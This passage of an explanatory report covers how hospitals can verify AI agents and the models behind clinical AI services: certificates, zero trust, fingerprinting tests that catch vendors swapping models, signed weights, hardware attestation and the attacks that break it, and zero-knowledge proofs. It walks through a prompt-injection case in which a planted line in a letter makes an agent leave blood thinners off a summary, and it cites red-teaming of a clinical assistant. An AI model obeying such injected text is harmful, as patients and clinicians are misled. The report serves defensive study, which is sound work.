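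Both companies sell what they recommend, but Hushmesh's criticism is fair. In the Portsmouth example, MHS GENESIS accepts the chain because it trusts one authorisation server, and anyone who took over that server could forge any chain. That is not enough reason for hospitals to start again. The military already has a certificate system that covers its people and machines, and extending it to agents seems much quicker than replacing it. Decentralised identifiers look more useful for agents from outside, where no shared authority exists.

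### Certificates for machines in the military

The US military has issued certificates to machines for many years. It calls a device, service or program with its own digital identity a non-person entity. The process resembles the one for people, except that a machine cannot present identification in person, so a human sponsor takes responsibility for it. The machine creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The sponsor submits the public key with the machine's name, a registration authority checks that the sponsor is authorized to request the certificate, and a certificate authority signs it.

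An AI agent could go through the same steps, and investigators could then question its sponsor. But while a server may keep its certificate for a year or more, a chart agent might run as fifty copies on a busy morning, each lasting two minutes, and no sponsor can fill in a request for every copy. The hospital could register the agent once and let a system such as SPIRE issue short-lived certificates to the copies. It would have to record which copy got which certificate, or it could not tell a hijacked session from the other forty-nine.

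Zero trust, a security approach that checks every request wherever it comes from, makes these identities more important. The Pentagon's 2022 zero trust strategy gave its organisations until the end of fiscal 2027 to reach a basic "target level". The activities it lists include putting certificates on managed devices and on other non-person entities that can use them. Under zero trust, MHS GENESIS has to check the medication agent as carefully as it would check an unknown system, even though the agent runs on Portsmouth's own network.

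AI agents are hard to fit into this plan. Under zero trust, an organisation grants as little access as possible, but an agent is useful partly because it can find what it needs. Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, said in August 2026 that AI had "completely spun ZeroTrust on its head" for this reason. He argued in Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026) that the only way to reconcile agents with zero trust was to begin with "a common identity system", which the government does not have across its agencies.

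The conflict is real but perhaps smaller than Cossa suggested. An agent that needs a thousand charts over a day can get a token for each patient when it starts on that patient's chart, instead of having standing access to all of them from the morning. This does not solve the problem for agents whose needs nobody can predict.

Breaking Defense described the emerging requirement as essentially a "digital birth certificate" for people, devices and agents. Cossa's office planned to start testing identity tools in working systems in autumn 2026. It serves intelligence agencies, not military hospitals, so the Defense Health Agency might use a different system.

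The name "birth certificate" is a little misleading, because a birth certificate records facts that never change, such as a date and a place, while an agent's model, instructions and tools can all change within a week of its creation. A record of the agent's origin would help an investigator find out who built it and who is responsible for it, but a receiving system also needs current information about the agent. That calls for something more like a licence, which expires and can be withdrawn by the issuer. Booth and colleagues raise the same issue when they ask whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only as long as a task.

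Adm. Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, wants access decisions to depend on a device's health, location and behaviour as well as its identity. He said the command needs to learn of a compromise "in minutes and not months". OpenAI took up to 54 days to document its agent's breach of the Medicare portal.

### 7.4 million authentications a day

Checking every request creates a heavy authentication load. The Advanced Technology Academic Research Center (ATARC), a non-profit that brings together government and industry technology staff, has estimated that 1,000 agents generate about 7.4 million authentication events a day, 148 times the figure for humans.

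The numbers are consistent. Dividing 7.4 million by 148 gives 50,000 events, or 50 a day each for 1,000 people. That is about one every ten minutes in an eight-hour day, which seems reasonable for someone who moves between several secure systems. Each agent would authenticate 7,400 times a day, or once every 12 seconds around the clock. A busy agent that checks in with every query could easily do that. A clinic's chart agent that works only during office hours would authenticate about every four seconds, which seems high.

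The result depends heavily on design. An agent that runs all day, uses 26 services and needs a new token for each service every five minutes would need 288 tokens per service, or 7,488 in total, which is very close to ATARC's figure. If the tokens lasted an hour, the total would fall to 624, and the ratio to people would be about 12 instead of 148. The estimate is best read as an illustration of what frequent checks can involve, not a forecast for any particular hospital.

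Spread evenly over a day, 7.4 million events come to about 86 a second, and ordinary servers can check signatures much faster than that. But if even 1% of the events needed a human decision, 1,000 employees would each face 74 approvals a day, and they would soon be approving them without reading. Bradley likewise said that cyber defences cannot depend on people reviewing logs by hand in a crisis. Hospitals will need software that looks for unusual patterns, and it can only do this well if the log distinguishes agents from people, because 7,400 logins a day is normal for one of ATARC's agents but would be suspicious for a nurse.

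### When a genuine agent reads a false instruction

Suppose every credential in the Portsmouth example is perfect. The medication agent opens the sailor's prescriptions and finds a scanned letter from an outside pharmacy. Somebody has added an instruction to the letter for AI systems to leave blood thinners off any summary. A language model reads both its instructions and its documents as text, and it does not always keep them apart. The agent follows that instruction, and the physician, who sees no blood thinner on the list, prescribes an anti-inflammatory drug that raises the sailor's risk of bleeding.

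This is prompt injection. The right agent acted for the right physician and opened only the records it had permission to open, so MHS GENESIS would log a normal request.

Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI systems, has reported manipulating Doctronic, an AI clinical assistant, through the text given to it. Because the testers were specialists trying to break the product, their results do not show how often it fails in ordinary use. The report is still relevant to credentials because the testers misled the genuine assistant, and a certificate identifying it as Doctronic would have been accurate throughout.

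Narrow credentials do limit the damage. If the false line had told the agent to collect the records of everyone on the sailor's ship, the request would have failed because the token covered only one patient. An instruction to change a prescription would also have failed because the token allowed only reading. But the agent could leave a drug off a list without any extra access. A commenter on NIST's post wrote that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission".

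Booth and colleagues ask how to prevent prompt injection and how to reduce the harm when it happens. They also propose tracking where an agent's instructions and data came from, so that a system can factor this in before letting the agent act. MHS GENESIS might then accept a routine query from an agent that had read only the physician's request and the hospital's own notes, but ask for a human check if the agent had just opened a letter from outside. The tokens in the example have no field for what an agent has read. Even with one, the physician would get many requests for checks, because most letters in a patient's chart are harmless and come from outside.

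## Testing which model is behind an interface

The certificates in the Portsmouth example identify the program that queries MHS GENESIS, but not the language model that the program calls. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that an operator could register a valid identity for an agent, let it earn a good reputation and then secretly replace its model.

Suppose Portsmouth tested a scribe in March and approved it with one model. The hospital sends each recording to the vendor's interface and gets a draft back. The draft may include a model name, but the vendor's software fills it in. A sentence like "Patient reports right knee pain for two weeks" would look the same whichever model wrote it. To learn more about which model is in use, someone has to send the interface many questions and study the answers together.

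### Why the model might change

A vendor can change a model without meaning to deceive anyone. It may install an update and forget to tell customers. It may also send some requests to a less busy variant when the requested version is busy. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this practice potentially benign in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Or the vendor may compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and often makes the model faster. Compression can have little effect on accuracy. In one of Cai and colleagues' comparisons, a large Llama model scored 78.17% on a general knowledge test before compression and 77.84% after.

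Other swaps save the vendor money at the customer's expense. A vendor that charges for a large model can send the requests to a small one and keep the difference. It can also run the right model but give it less time to reason. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to audit for this downgrade. The vendor's motive matters in any later dispute, but whatever the motive, Portsmouth's March test covered a different system from the one now in use.

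### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one unusual answer proves little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the interface and one from a copy of the model that the auditor trusts. They measure the distance between the sets with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

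MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2 × E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are two answers from the trusted copy, and s and s′ are two answers from the interface. k scores how alike two answers are, and E averages that score over all such pairs. The first term measures how alike the trusted copy's answers are to each other, and the second does the same for the interface's answers. The third uses pairs with one answer from each source. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources are about as alike as answers from the same source, and the total is near zero.

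Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple k that counts the positions where two answers match. Suppose the trusted copy describes the sailor's visit as "knee hurts today" and "knee aches today", and the interface returns "knee aches now" and "knee hurts now". The trusted copy's two answers match in two places, and so do the interface's. The four pairs with one answer from each source match in one, two, two and one places, an average of 1.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

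To find out whether 1 is large, the auditor shuffles the four answers into new pairs and repeats the calculation. There are only three ways to split four answers into two pairs, and they give 1, 1 and −2. The real grouping scores no higher than one of the shuffled ones, so there is no good evidence of a swap, even though the interface wrote "now" both times and the trusted copy never did. With four answers, no result could be convincing, because the real grouping would score highest one time in three by chance.

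Gao and colleagues' test used 20 to 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each. In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, it typically caught a real change about three times in four (median power 77.4%), but it detected the mildest compression much less often. When they compared text character by character, as an outsider often has to, the test caught every swap between unrelated models but only about 75% of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

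In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, each being one model as offered by one company. Nine companies were selling access to four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could run trusted copies themselves. Eleven endpoints differed from these copies, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

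A difference could come from compression, a faulty setting or another model, and the test does not show which. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test. The paper discloses this and adds that Together learned of the results only when the paper was published.

### Questions that give a model away

A hospital that isn't getting the model it expected may also want to know which one it is getting. Asking the model is unreliable. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that a model called SOLAR identified itself as GPT-3 and a small Microsoft model identified itself as GPT-4, probably because their training data included other models' output. An operator can also put a false name in the system prompt.

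LLMmap, a tool by Pasquini and colleagues, sends a model eight chosen questions and uses a classifier to identify it from the answers. Asking "Who created you?" is useful because even a wrong answer can be typical of one model. Harmful requests also work well, since models refuse in different words. Other useful questions mix several languages or make no sense.

To train the classifier, the researchers collected answers from 42 models, each under 75 combinations of system prompts and other settings. When tested on settings not used in training, it identified the right model 95.3% of the time with eight questions and 90% with three. Accuracy was 81.2% for models that were missing from the training data but had an entry in the tool's database.

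LLMmap suits a clinical product better than a test that needs matching settings, because the vendor of an AI scribe normally adds hidden instructions. But the vendor may also have retrained a general model on medical text. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on the harder task of identifying which model a modified model came from. LLMmap's first guess was right in 5 of 22 cases, and the right answer was among its top three guesses in 11.

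A vendor can also interfere with the test. When Pasquini and colleagues altered a model's answers to two types of question, LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by switching to other questions, so neither the vendor nor the tester has a lasting advantage.

### Partial swaps

Cai and colleagues showed how a dishonest provider could get past tests of this kind. Their text classifiers did no better than chance at telling compressed models from the originals. The equality test could sometimes detect compression in a large model, but when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, it raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same rate it was designed to have for an honest provider. A provider could defeat a fixed list of test questions by recognising them and sending only those to the approved model.

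The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are stronger evidence than the words alone. However, many providers do not release these probabilities, and the auditor also needs the model's weights for comparison. Cai and colleagues considered signed evidence from the hardware more robust, but the provider must agree to supply it.

Later tests handle partial swaps better. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes an audit called IRIS, which requests short strings of random numbers. Language models are bad at producing random numbers, and each model overuses certain digits and patterns. IRIS counts the answers that would be unusual for the approved model. When 30% of 80 requests went to a substitute, it detected the swap 85% of the time on average. It raised a false alarm in 1.7% of cases with no swap. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 model pairs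 because the two models were too hard to tell apart. Some of the excluded pairs were closely related models, and a vendor that wants to save money secretly might well substitute a smaller model from the same family.

Rare swaps take far more requests to detect. Suppose half of the substitute's answers are ones the approved model would never produce. If 30% of requests go to the substitute, 15% of all answers will reveal the swap, and about 20 requests are enough for a 95% chance of seeing one. If only 1% of requests go to the substitute, the auditor needs about 600 requests, or 30 times as many. When the two models are so alike that no single answer can reveal the swap, the number of requests needed grows with the inverse square of the substitute's share, so the same drop from 30% to 1% requires about 900 times as many.

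*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) describes the cheapest recent test, which is also among the simplest. The tester asks a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares how often the model picks each option with stored results from a trusted source. The paper covers 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in all 240 combinations of a claimed model and a substitute. For the four claimed models studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. Auditing one of these four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

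Some questions separate a given pair of models well and others not at all, so the test gives the most weight to the strongest result. Each question yields a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if both sources run the same model. The test converts every p-value into tan[π(0.5 − p)], averages the results and converts the average back to a p-value. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005, which is strong evidence that the models differ. A plain average would be 0.4, which would not indicate a difference.

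Such sensitive tests also react to harmless differences. IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of companies running the same open model, because of differences in compression and software. Miao and colleagues found that a changed setting could cause an alarm even when the model was the right one. Portsmouth might therefore get an alarm because its vendor had added a line to the system prompt. It would want to know about that change too, but accusing the vendor of selling a cheaper model would be wrong.

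### What resellers deliver

The worst public results come from unofficial resellers, which offer access to well-known models, often in countries the developers do not serve. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used LLMmap to audit 24 endpoints from three resellers. Eleven endpoints failed, and price did not predict quality. Two of the three resellers sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

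All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint when tested with LLMmap, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own interface. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. This is the most worrying case for a hospital, which needs to repeat its accuracy tests as well, because checking only the model's identity would have led it to approve a service that got most of the exam questions wrong.

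These resellers' failure rate is a poor guide to the military's scribe, because companies with defence contracts have much more to lose.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 response in 100 comes from a swapped model, and a test is right 95% of the time on both swapped and genuine responses. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are swapped, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine responses, which is 495. Of the 590 flagged responses, only 95, or about 16%, are swapped.

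| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

A test that is right 95% of the time from a single response would be very good. When choosing among 17 models, IRIS identified the right one 68% of the time from one answer and 98% of the time from 32 answers. Those answers were strings of digits, chosen to expose the model. A clinic note edited by a doctor would probably be harder to trace to a model.

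In trials where the researchers knew which model was running, *Real Money, Fake Models* measured a 3% false alarm rate and a 5% miss rate for LLMmap, compared with 4.67% and 18.67% for the equality test. If 1 endpoint in 100 were running the wrong model, about 24% of LLMmap's alarms and 15% of the equality test's would be true. Among the resellers, where swaps seem to be common, most alarms would be true.

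A second, independent test would make the alarms much more reliable. If Portsmouth ran one with the same 95% accuracy on everything the first had flagged, about 78% of the remaining alarms would be true. Portsmouth can do this with an endpoint by sending new questions, but not with a single finished note, because running the same test on the same words would mostly repeat the same mistake.

### Testing the scribe at a military clinic

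Pasquini and colleagues ran LLMmap only on systems they controlled, and they advise others to get explicit permission from the application's owner, because probing a system can breach privacy policies or confidentiality agreements. A doctor at Portsmouth should therefore not send probing questions to the scribe. The Defense Health Agency is better placed to test it because, as the customer, it can include the right to test in the contract. The Ohio hospital cannot test the scribe because it receives only the notes.

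A scribe also takes recordings of visits as input, so a tester may have no way to ask it for a random number. The agency could ask for direct access to the model behind the product, but it would then have to trust that recordings of real visits go to the same model. It could also have actors record scripted appointments and play them to the scribe many times. This is slower, but it tests the whole product, and the vendor would have more trouble telling the recordings from real visits. The agency would need a separate copy of the record system to keep the invented patients out of MHS GENESIS.

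The next problem is what to compare the answers with. Some tests are impossible without the weights. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that takes a single answer from the interface and typically 100 from a local copy, then checks how highly the copy ranked each word the interface chose. For a secret model, the agency has other options:

- It could save several hundred answers on the day it approves the scribe and compare later answers with those. Gao and colleagues suggest using an earlier sample in this way. It would detect a change since approval, but it could not confirm that the vendor had supplied the promised model in the first place.
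- It could use the model developer's own public interface as the reference, as Miao and colleagues do for most of their models. The agency would then be trusting the developer, and the military's version might differ for legitimate reasons, such as separate servers or extra filters.
- It could pay an independent laboratory to hold a sealed copy of the approved system and run the comparison. This would be the best reference, but the vendor would have to hand over its most valuable property.

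Even a perfect test in December would be weak evidence of which model the scribe used to draft the sailor's note in June. The vendor may have changed the model several times since then, and nobody can now test the June version. *Real Money, Fake Models* likewise warns that passing a test in one period does not verify the model behind later requests. Some resellers nevertheless display "model verification passed" badges, and *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) lists public websites that rank resellers.

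Regular testing is still worthwhile. Suppose a vendor moves all of the scribe's traffic to a cheaper model for three weeks. If the agency tests every week and each test has a 77% chance of detecting the swap, the chance that all three tests miss it is about 1%. This assumes that the tests are independent and that Gao and colleagues' simulated result applies to clinic notes, which nobody has shown. At Miao and colleagues' highest price, daily testing would cost less than $20 a year, although scripted visits would cost far more.

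The risk of being caught should also discourage a vendor with a large contract from swapping models, especially if it cannot tell which recordings are tests. It would discourage a brief swap less, because a change that lasts one afternoon would probably fall between two tests. The agency would have to choose a strict threshold, because a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise two or three false alarms a year, and staff might learn to ignore them. A 1% rate would produce about one every two years.

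The results are most useful if the agency keeps them. If the scribe passed on 1 June and failed on 8 June, staff looking for misassigned allergies would know to start with notes drafted from 1 June onwards, including the sailor's note of 9 June. But if the vendor had moved only 30% of its traffic to the cheaper model, the approved model would still be more likely to have drafted that note.

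## Proving which model ran: signed weights, attested hardware and mathematical proofs

Comparing a scribe's answers with stored ones gives only probabilistic evidence about whether the vendor is running the approved model. A cooperative vendor can give the Defense Health Agency much better evidence by signing the model's files, running them on hardware that signs a statement of what it has loaded, or supplying a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular draft. The evidence gets stronger in that order, but also harder to obtain.

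### Signing the model's files

A language model usually arrives as several files. The largest hold the weights, and smaller ones hold settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process. A change to any of these files can change the output. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format that covers all the files with one signature, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

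The developer's software computes a hash of every file and writes the hashes in a list. For an invented scribe model, with the hashes shortened, the list might be:

```
weights-1.safetensors   9f2c...
weights-2.safetensors   41ab...
tokenizer.json          c07e...
config.json             5d18...
```

The developer signs the list. Before loading the model, Portsmouth uses its own software to hash the files again, compare the results with the list and check the signature. Changing even one of the model's billions of weights makes the check fail.

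Portsmouth must also specify whose signature it expects, because an attacker can sign a tampered model with a valid key of their own. The developer can use an ordinary certificate, or sign through Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to a login so the developer does not have to guard a key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool for signing and checking models. NVIDIA uses the OpenSSF format to sign each version of the models it publishes.

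A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the developer released, but not that they are safe. An internet-draft by Sharif, a proposal submitted to the IETF, cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to compromise a language model of any size. A developer who didn't know about the poisoning could sign such a model, and the signature would still be valid.

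Compression also complicates the check because it changes the weight files, so the developer's signature no longer matches them. The host would have to sign the compressed files, and Portsmouth would have to decide whether to accept the host's signature. The signed list also leaves out the vendor's system prompt.

The larger problem is that a signature verifies the files on a disk, not which model runs. A vendor could check its signed model and a minute later send the sailor's recording to a cheaper one. Portsmouth's scribe runs on the vendor's machines, so the hospital never sees the files.

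### Attestation, step by step

To find out what the vendor's server is running, Portsmouth needs evidence from the server itself. The server's processor may have a trusted execution environment. Intel's versions of this technology are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia has a counterpart for its graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of a language model's calculations. The industry calls this approach confidential computing.

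Before the hospital sends a recording, its key service and the server go through five steps:

1. The key service picks a random number, say 730,114, and sends it to the server as a challenge. A report that the server made last week cannot contain this number, so the vendor cannot reuse an old one.
2. The processor hashes the software that it loads into the protected area. That software then hashes the model's files and the system prompt, and checks the files against the developer's signed list.
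3. The software creates a new pair of keys inside the protected area. The processor signs a report containing the challenge, the hashes and the new public key.
4. The key service checks the processor's signature against the chip maker's certificates, looks for 730,114, and compares the hashes with a list of approved values. It also checks that the server has the latest security updates.
5. If everything matches, the key service releases the key that decrypts the recording. It encrypts that key so that only the holder of the new private key can read it.

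The last step enforces the check, because a server running the wrong software cannot access the recording. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a more common arrangement, in which a key service gives secrets to any program with the right account and relies on the system that manages the servers to assign those accounts correctly. Confidential AI sells the stricter arrangement, but the weakness it describes is real, since whoever controls the management system can get the keys.

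Portsmouth does not need a copy of the weights for any of this. If the server reported the hash 9f2c when the hospital tested the scribe in March and reports 9f2c in June, the weights are the same. The statistical tests could not prove this, however many questions the hospital asked.

The hardware checks the weights only indirectly, though, because it measures the software that measures the weights. If a flaw makes that software report the wrong hash, the processor will sign it. Someone therefore has to examine the software before its hash goes on the approved list, and again after each update. A vendor that retunes its scribe every month would also need a new approved hash for the weights each month.

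The software in the processor's protected area also has to check the GPU's own report before sending the GPU any weights. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) examined Nvidia's system partly because the company's public material covers some of the technical details only briefly. A hospital would find it hard to judge for itself how much to rely on the system.

Confidential computing slows the model down a little. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests, and almost none for large models and long texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the CPU and the GPU. At 7%, a draft that takes 20 seconds would take 21.4, a difference doctors are unlikely to notice. The figure may be different on Nvidia's newer chips.

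### Tying the draft to the report

A vendor could keep one honest server to answer every challenge and have a cheaper model elsewhere write the drafts. The report would be accurate and the hospital would still get the wrong model. To rule this out, the software in the protected area has to sign each draft with the private key it created there. It might sign a record like this one, which is invented and shortened:

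```json
{
  "attestation_report": "sha256:51c0...",
  "model_files": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "system_prompt": "sha256:77e4...",
  "input": "sha256:b3d9...",
  "output": "sha256:0a6f...",
  "time": "2026-06-09T09:20:00Z"
}
```

The Ohio hospital could then check that the draft matches the `output` hash, that the signature matches the public key in the report, that the report has the chip maker's signature, and that the hashes belong to an approved model. Sharif's internet-draft proposes a similar scheme, with signing keys bound to a particular running model and a signature on every output. Anyone can submit an internet-draft, so the scheme is not yet a standard.

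Once the doctor edits the draft, for example by changing "left knee" to "right knee", the note no longer matches the hash, and the signature can't verify the text in the chart. Portsmouth would have to keep the unedited draft with its signed record and link the final note to both. The `input` hash can confirm that a recording is the one the model processed, but only while a copy of the recording exists, which is seven days for the military's scribe.

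An investigator with the draft and the record could prove which model generated the false penicillin allergy, but the proof would not show that the allergy was false.

Tying the report to the network connection has proved harder than tying it to the draft. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tested seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting data to a compromised machine that the client accepted as genuine. The protocol mainly checks which software a machine runs and does little to verify whose machine it is. The problem affects products in use, including the system behind some of WhatsApp's AI features.

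### What attackers have shown

Who owns the server matters because several research teams have broken these environments by getting inside the machine. Two such attacks became public in September 2025. In Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a device for less than 50 euros and used it to extract sensitive data from protected Intel and AMD servers. In WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with equipment costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The work took under 45 minutes, according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. An attacker with that key can sign a report describing any software they like.

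In October, TEE.fail extended WireTap to newer servers at about the same cost, and the researchers extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek explained that an attacker can also use such keys against Nvidia's system and run AI workloads without the protection customers expect. A dishonest vendor could use the keys in the same way.

The attacks have become cheaper and easier to hide. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged attestation evidence on Intel TDX after one brief visit to the server, using $159 worth of parts, not counting labour. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this is the first attack to tamper with an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading from it.

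Two other attacks from 2026 don't require physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked let a malicious cloud host forge AMD's attestation reports with a 100% success rate. *Mior* (2026) describes a second software-only attack on the same part of AMD's processors, with the same result.

| Attack | Access | Cost of parts | Could it forge a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | The server's motherboard | Under €50 | Yes, according to Intel, because it puts SGX's attestation keys at risk |
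| WireTap (2025) | The inside of the server | Under $1,000 | Yes, for Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | The inside of the server and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Yes, for Intel, AMD and Nvidia |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and control of the server's software | $159 | Yes, for Intel TDX |
| Fabricked and Mior (2026) | Control of the server's software only | None | Yes, for AMD SEV-SNP |

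The chip makers do not regard the physical attacks of 2025 as flaws. Intel (2025) said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection it had promised, and that it would not add them to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It took the same position on TEE.fail (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025). AMD planned no fixes for TEE.fail (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) or for an attack that KU Leuven researchers and others had reported (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*).

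Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against. His objection is fair when applied to the marketing, since the makers sell confidential computing as protection even from the company that runs the server. AMD can answer that its technical paper on SEV-SNP lists physical attacks as out of scope, though a hospital that read only the marketing would not know this.

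Intel pointed to a stronger TDX memory setting that gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge an attestation report with that setting switched on.

### A guarded data centre and a captured server

The physical attacks matter less for a server in a locked data centre, provided that the people with keys to the room are not under suspicion. A hacker in another country cannot fit a device to the motherboard. An employee who moves the scribe to the wrong model by mistake will not have tampered with the hardware, so the next attestation report will reveal the error.

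The Defense Health Agency has a different worry, that the vendor itself might swap the model. A vendor that owns the building has all the access these attacks require, and KU Leuven's researchers say their attack leaves no trace. Attestation is therefore much better evidence when a third party houses the servers. The agency could require the vendor to run its scribe in a government data centre, where the vendor would supply the software but could not open the machines.

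In line with this arrangement, Intel says that anyone relying on a report should know how well the owner protects the machine, and that an owner can identify its own machines by their certificates during attestation. Portsmouth's key service could then accept reports only from a list of servers that the agency had inspected. A forged report from any other server would fail the check, unless the forger had also gained access to a server on the list. WireTap's researchers similarly recommended that networks stop letting strangers join as trusted members without further checks.

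A small server at an aid post or on a ship has no such protection once an enemy captures it. The enemy can take weeks over an attack that researchers completed in under 45 minutes. It would be sensible to assume that the keys are lost as soon as the equipment is, and to plan for that:

- Each server should have its own keys, so that the loss of one does not expose the others.
- The key service should release keys that expire within hours or days.
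- Someone has to report the loss quickly, and receiving systems have to stop accepting the server's reports at once.

Even then, a thief with the attestation key can sign a report today and date it last month. A hospital can safely trust only the reports that reached the network before the key was stolen, which is a problem for disconnected units, whose records arrive late.

Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. This should make the chip itself harder to attack, but the physical attacks in the table took place outside the processor.

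### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof would let Portsmouth verify the model without trusting the chip maker or anyone near the server. It works because checking a calculation can take far less effort than doing it.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose a vendor multiplies two small ones and reports the result:

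```
A = [1 2]    B = [5 6]    C = [19 22]
    [3 4]        [7 8]        [43 50]
```

To check that C is A times B, Portsmouth picks two random numbers, say 2 and 1. It multiplies B by them and gets 5 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 16 and 7 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 22. It multiplies A by those two results and gets 60 and 136. Then it multiplies C by 2 and 1 and again gets 60 and 136. If the vendor had reported 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 137 and the check would have failed.

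With grids this small, the check saves no work. For grids with 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying by the ordinary method takes about 69 billion steps, and the check takes about 50 million. If Portsmouth picks its numbers from a range of a million, a wrong result has at most a one in a million chance of passing.

The example still requires Portsmouth to see A, which in a real model would contain the weights. A zero-knowledge proof hides them. The vendor publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash and prevents the vendor from changing them later. The vendor then turns the run into a long series of equations and produces a short proof that all of them hold for the committed weights, the recording and the draft. Portsmouth can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance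 and Watermarking for Generative AI*, point out that hiding the weights matters in defence, where they may be controlled material.

Producing the proof takes the vendor far longer than running the model. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva put the time at tens of seconds for image-recognition models about the size of ResNet, a family with tens of millions of weights, and say the method still takes a lot of computation for large generative models. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved a run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving the notes for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would take up to five hours. If each of the 228 providers at Walter Reed who have the scribe saw as many patients, the vendor would need about 48 proving machines running day and night. That many machines would be expensive for routine notes, but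 the vendor could afford to prove the few that end up in dispute, as long as it still has the input.

### Running a sample again

An auditor who has the weights can instead rerun some of the requests, which takes much less computation. The vendor has to sign every draft before it learns which ones the auditor will check. Otherwise, it could use the approved model only for those. As with the statistical tests, rare swaps take many checks to find. If 1% of drafts come from a cheaper model, the auditor needs to check about 300 for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

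The auditor also has to rerun a request before the hospital's system deletes the recording. If the vendor instead makes a zero-knowledge proof on the day of the request, the hospital can check it years later against a stored commitment to the recording.

Small numerical differences between machines make reruns harder to judge. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 back to 1,000, so adding 0.4 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order can depend on the chip and on how many other requests it is handling.

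The differences between machines are tiny, but they can change the output because a model picks each word by comparing scores. If "left" and "right" have almost the same score, one machine may write "left knee" and another "right knee", and the rest of the text may differ too. An auditor can avoid part of the problem by feeding the vendor's draft through the model and checking whether each word was a likely choice. This check must still tolerate small mismatches, so a slightly compressed version of the model may pass it.

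Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the rounding problem, but they generally work with whole numbers, so the vendor has to convert a weight such as 0.4273 into something like 4,273 and keep track of the decimal point. The proof then covers the converted model, which may differ slightly from the original, so Portsmouth would have to run its March accuracy tests on the converted version.

### A test of attestation without the hardware

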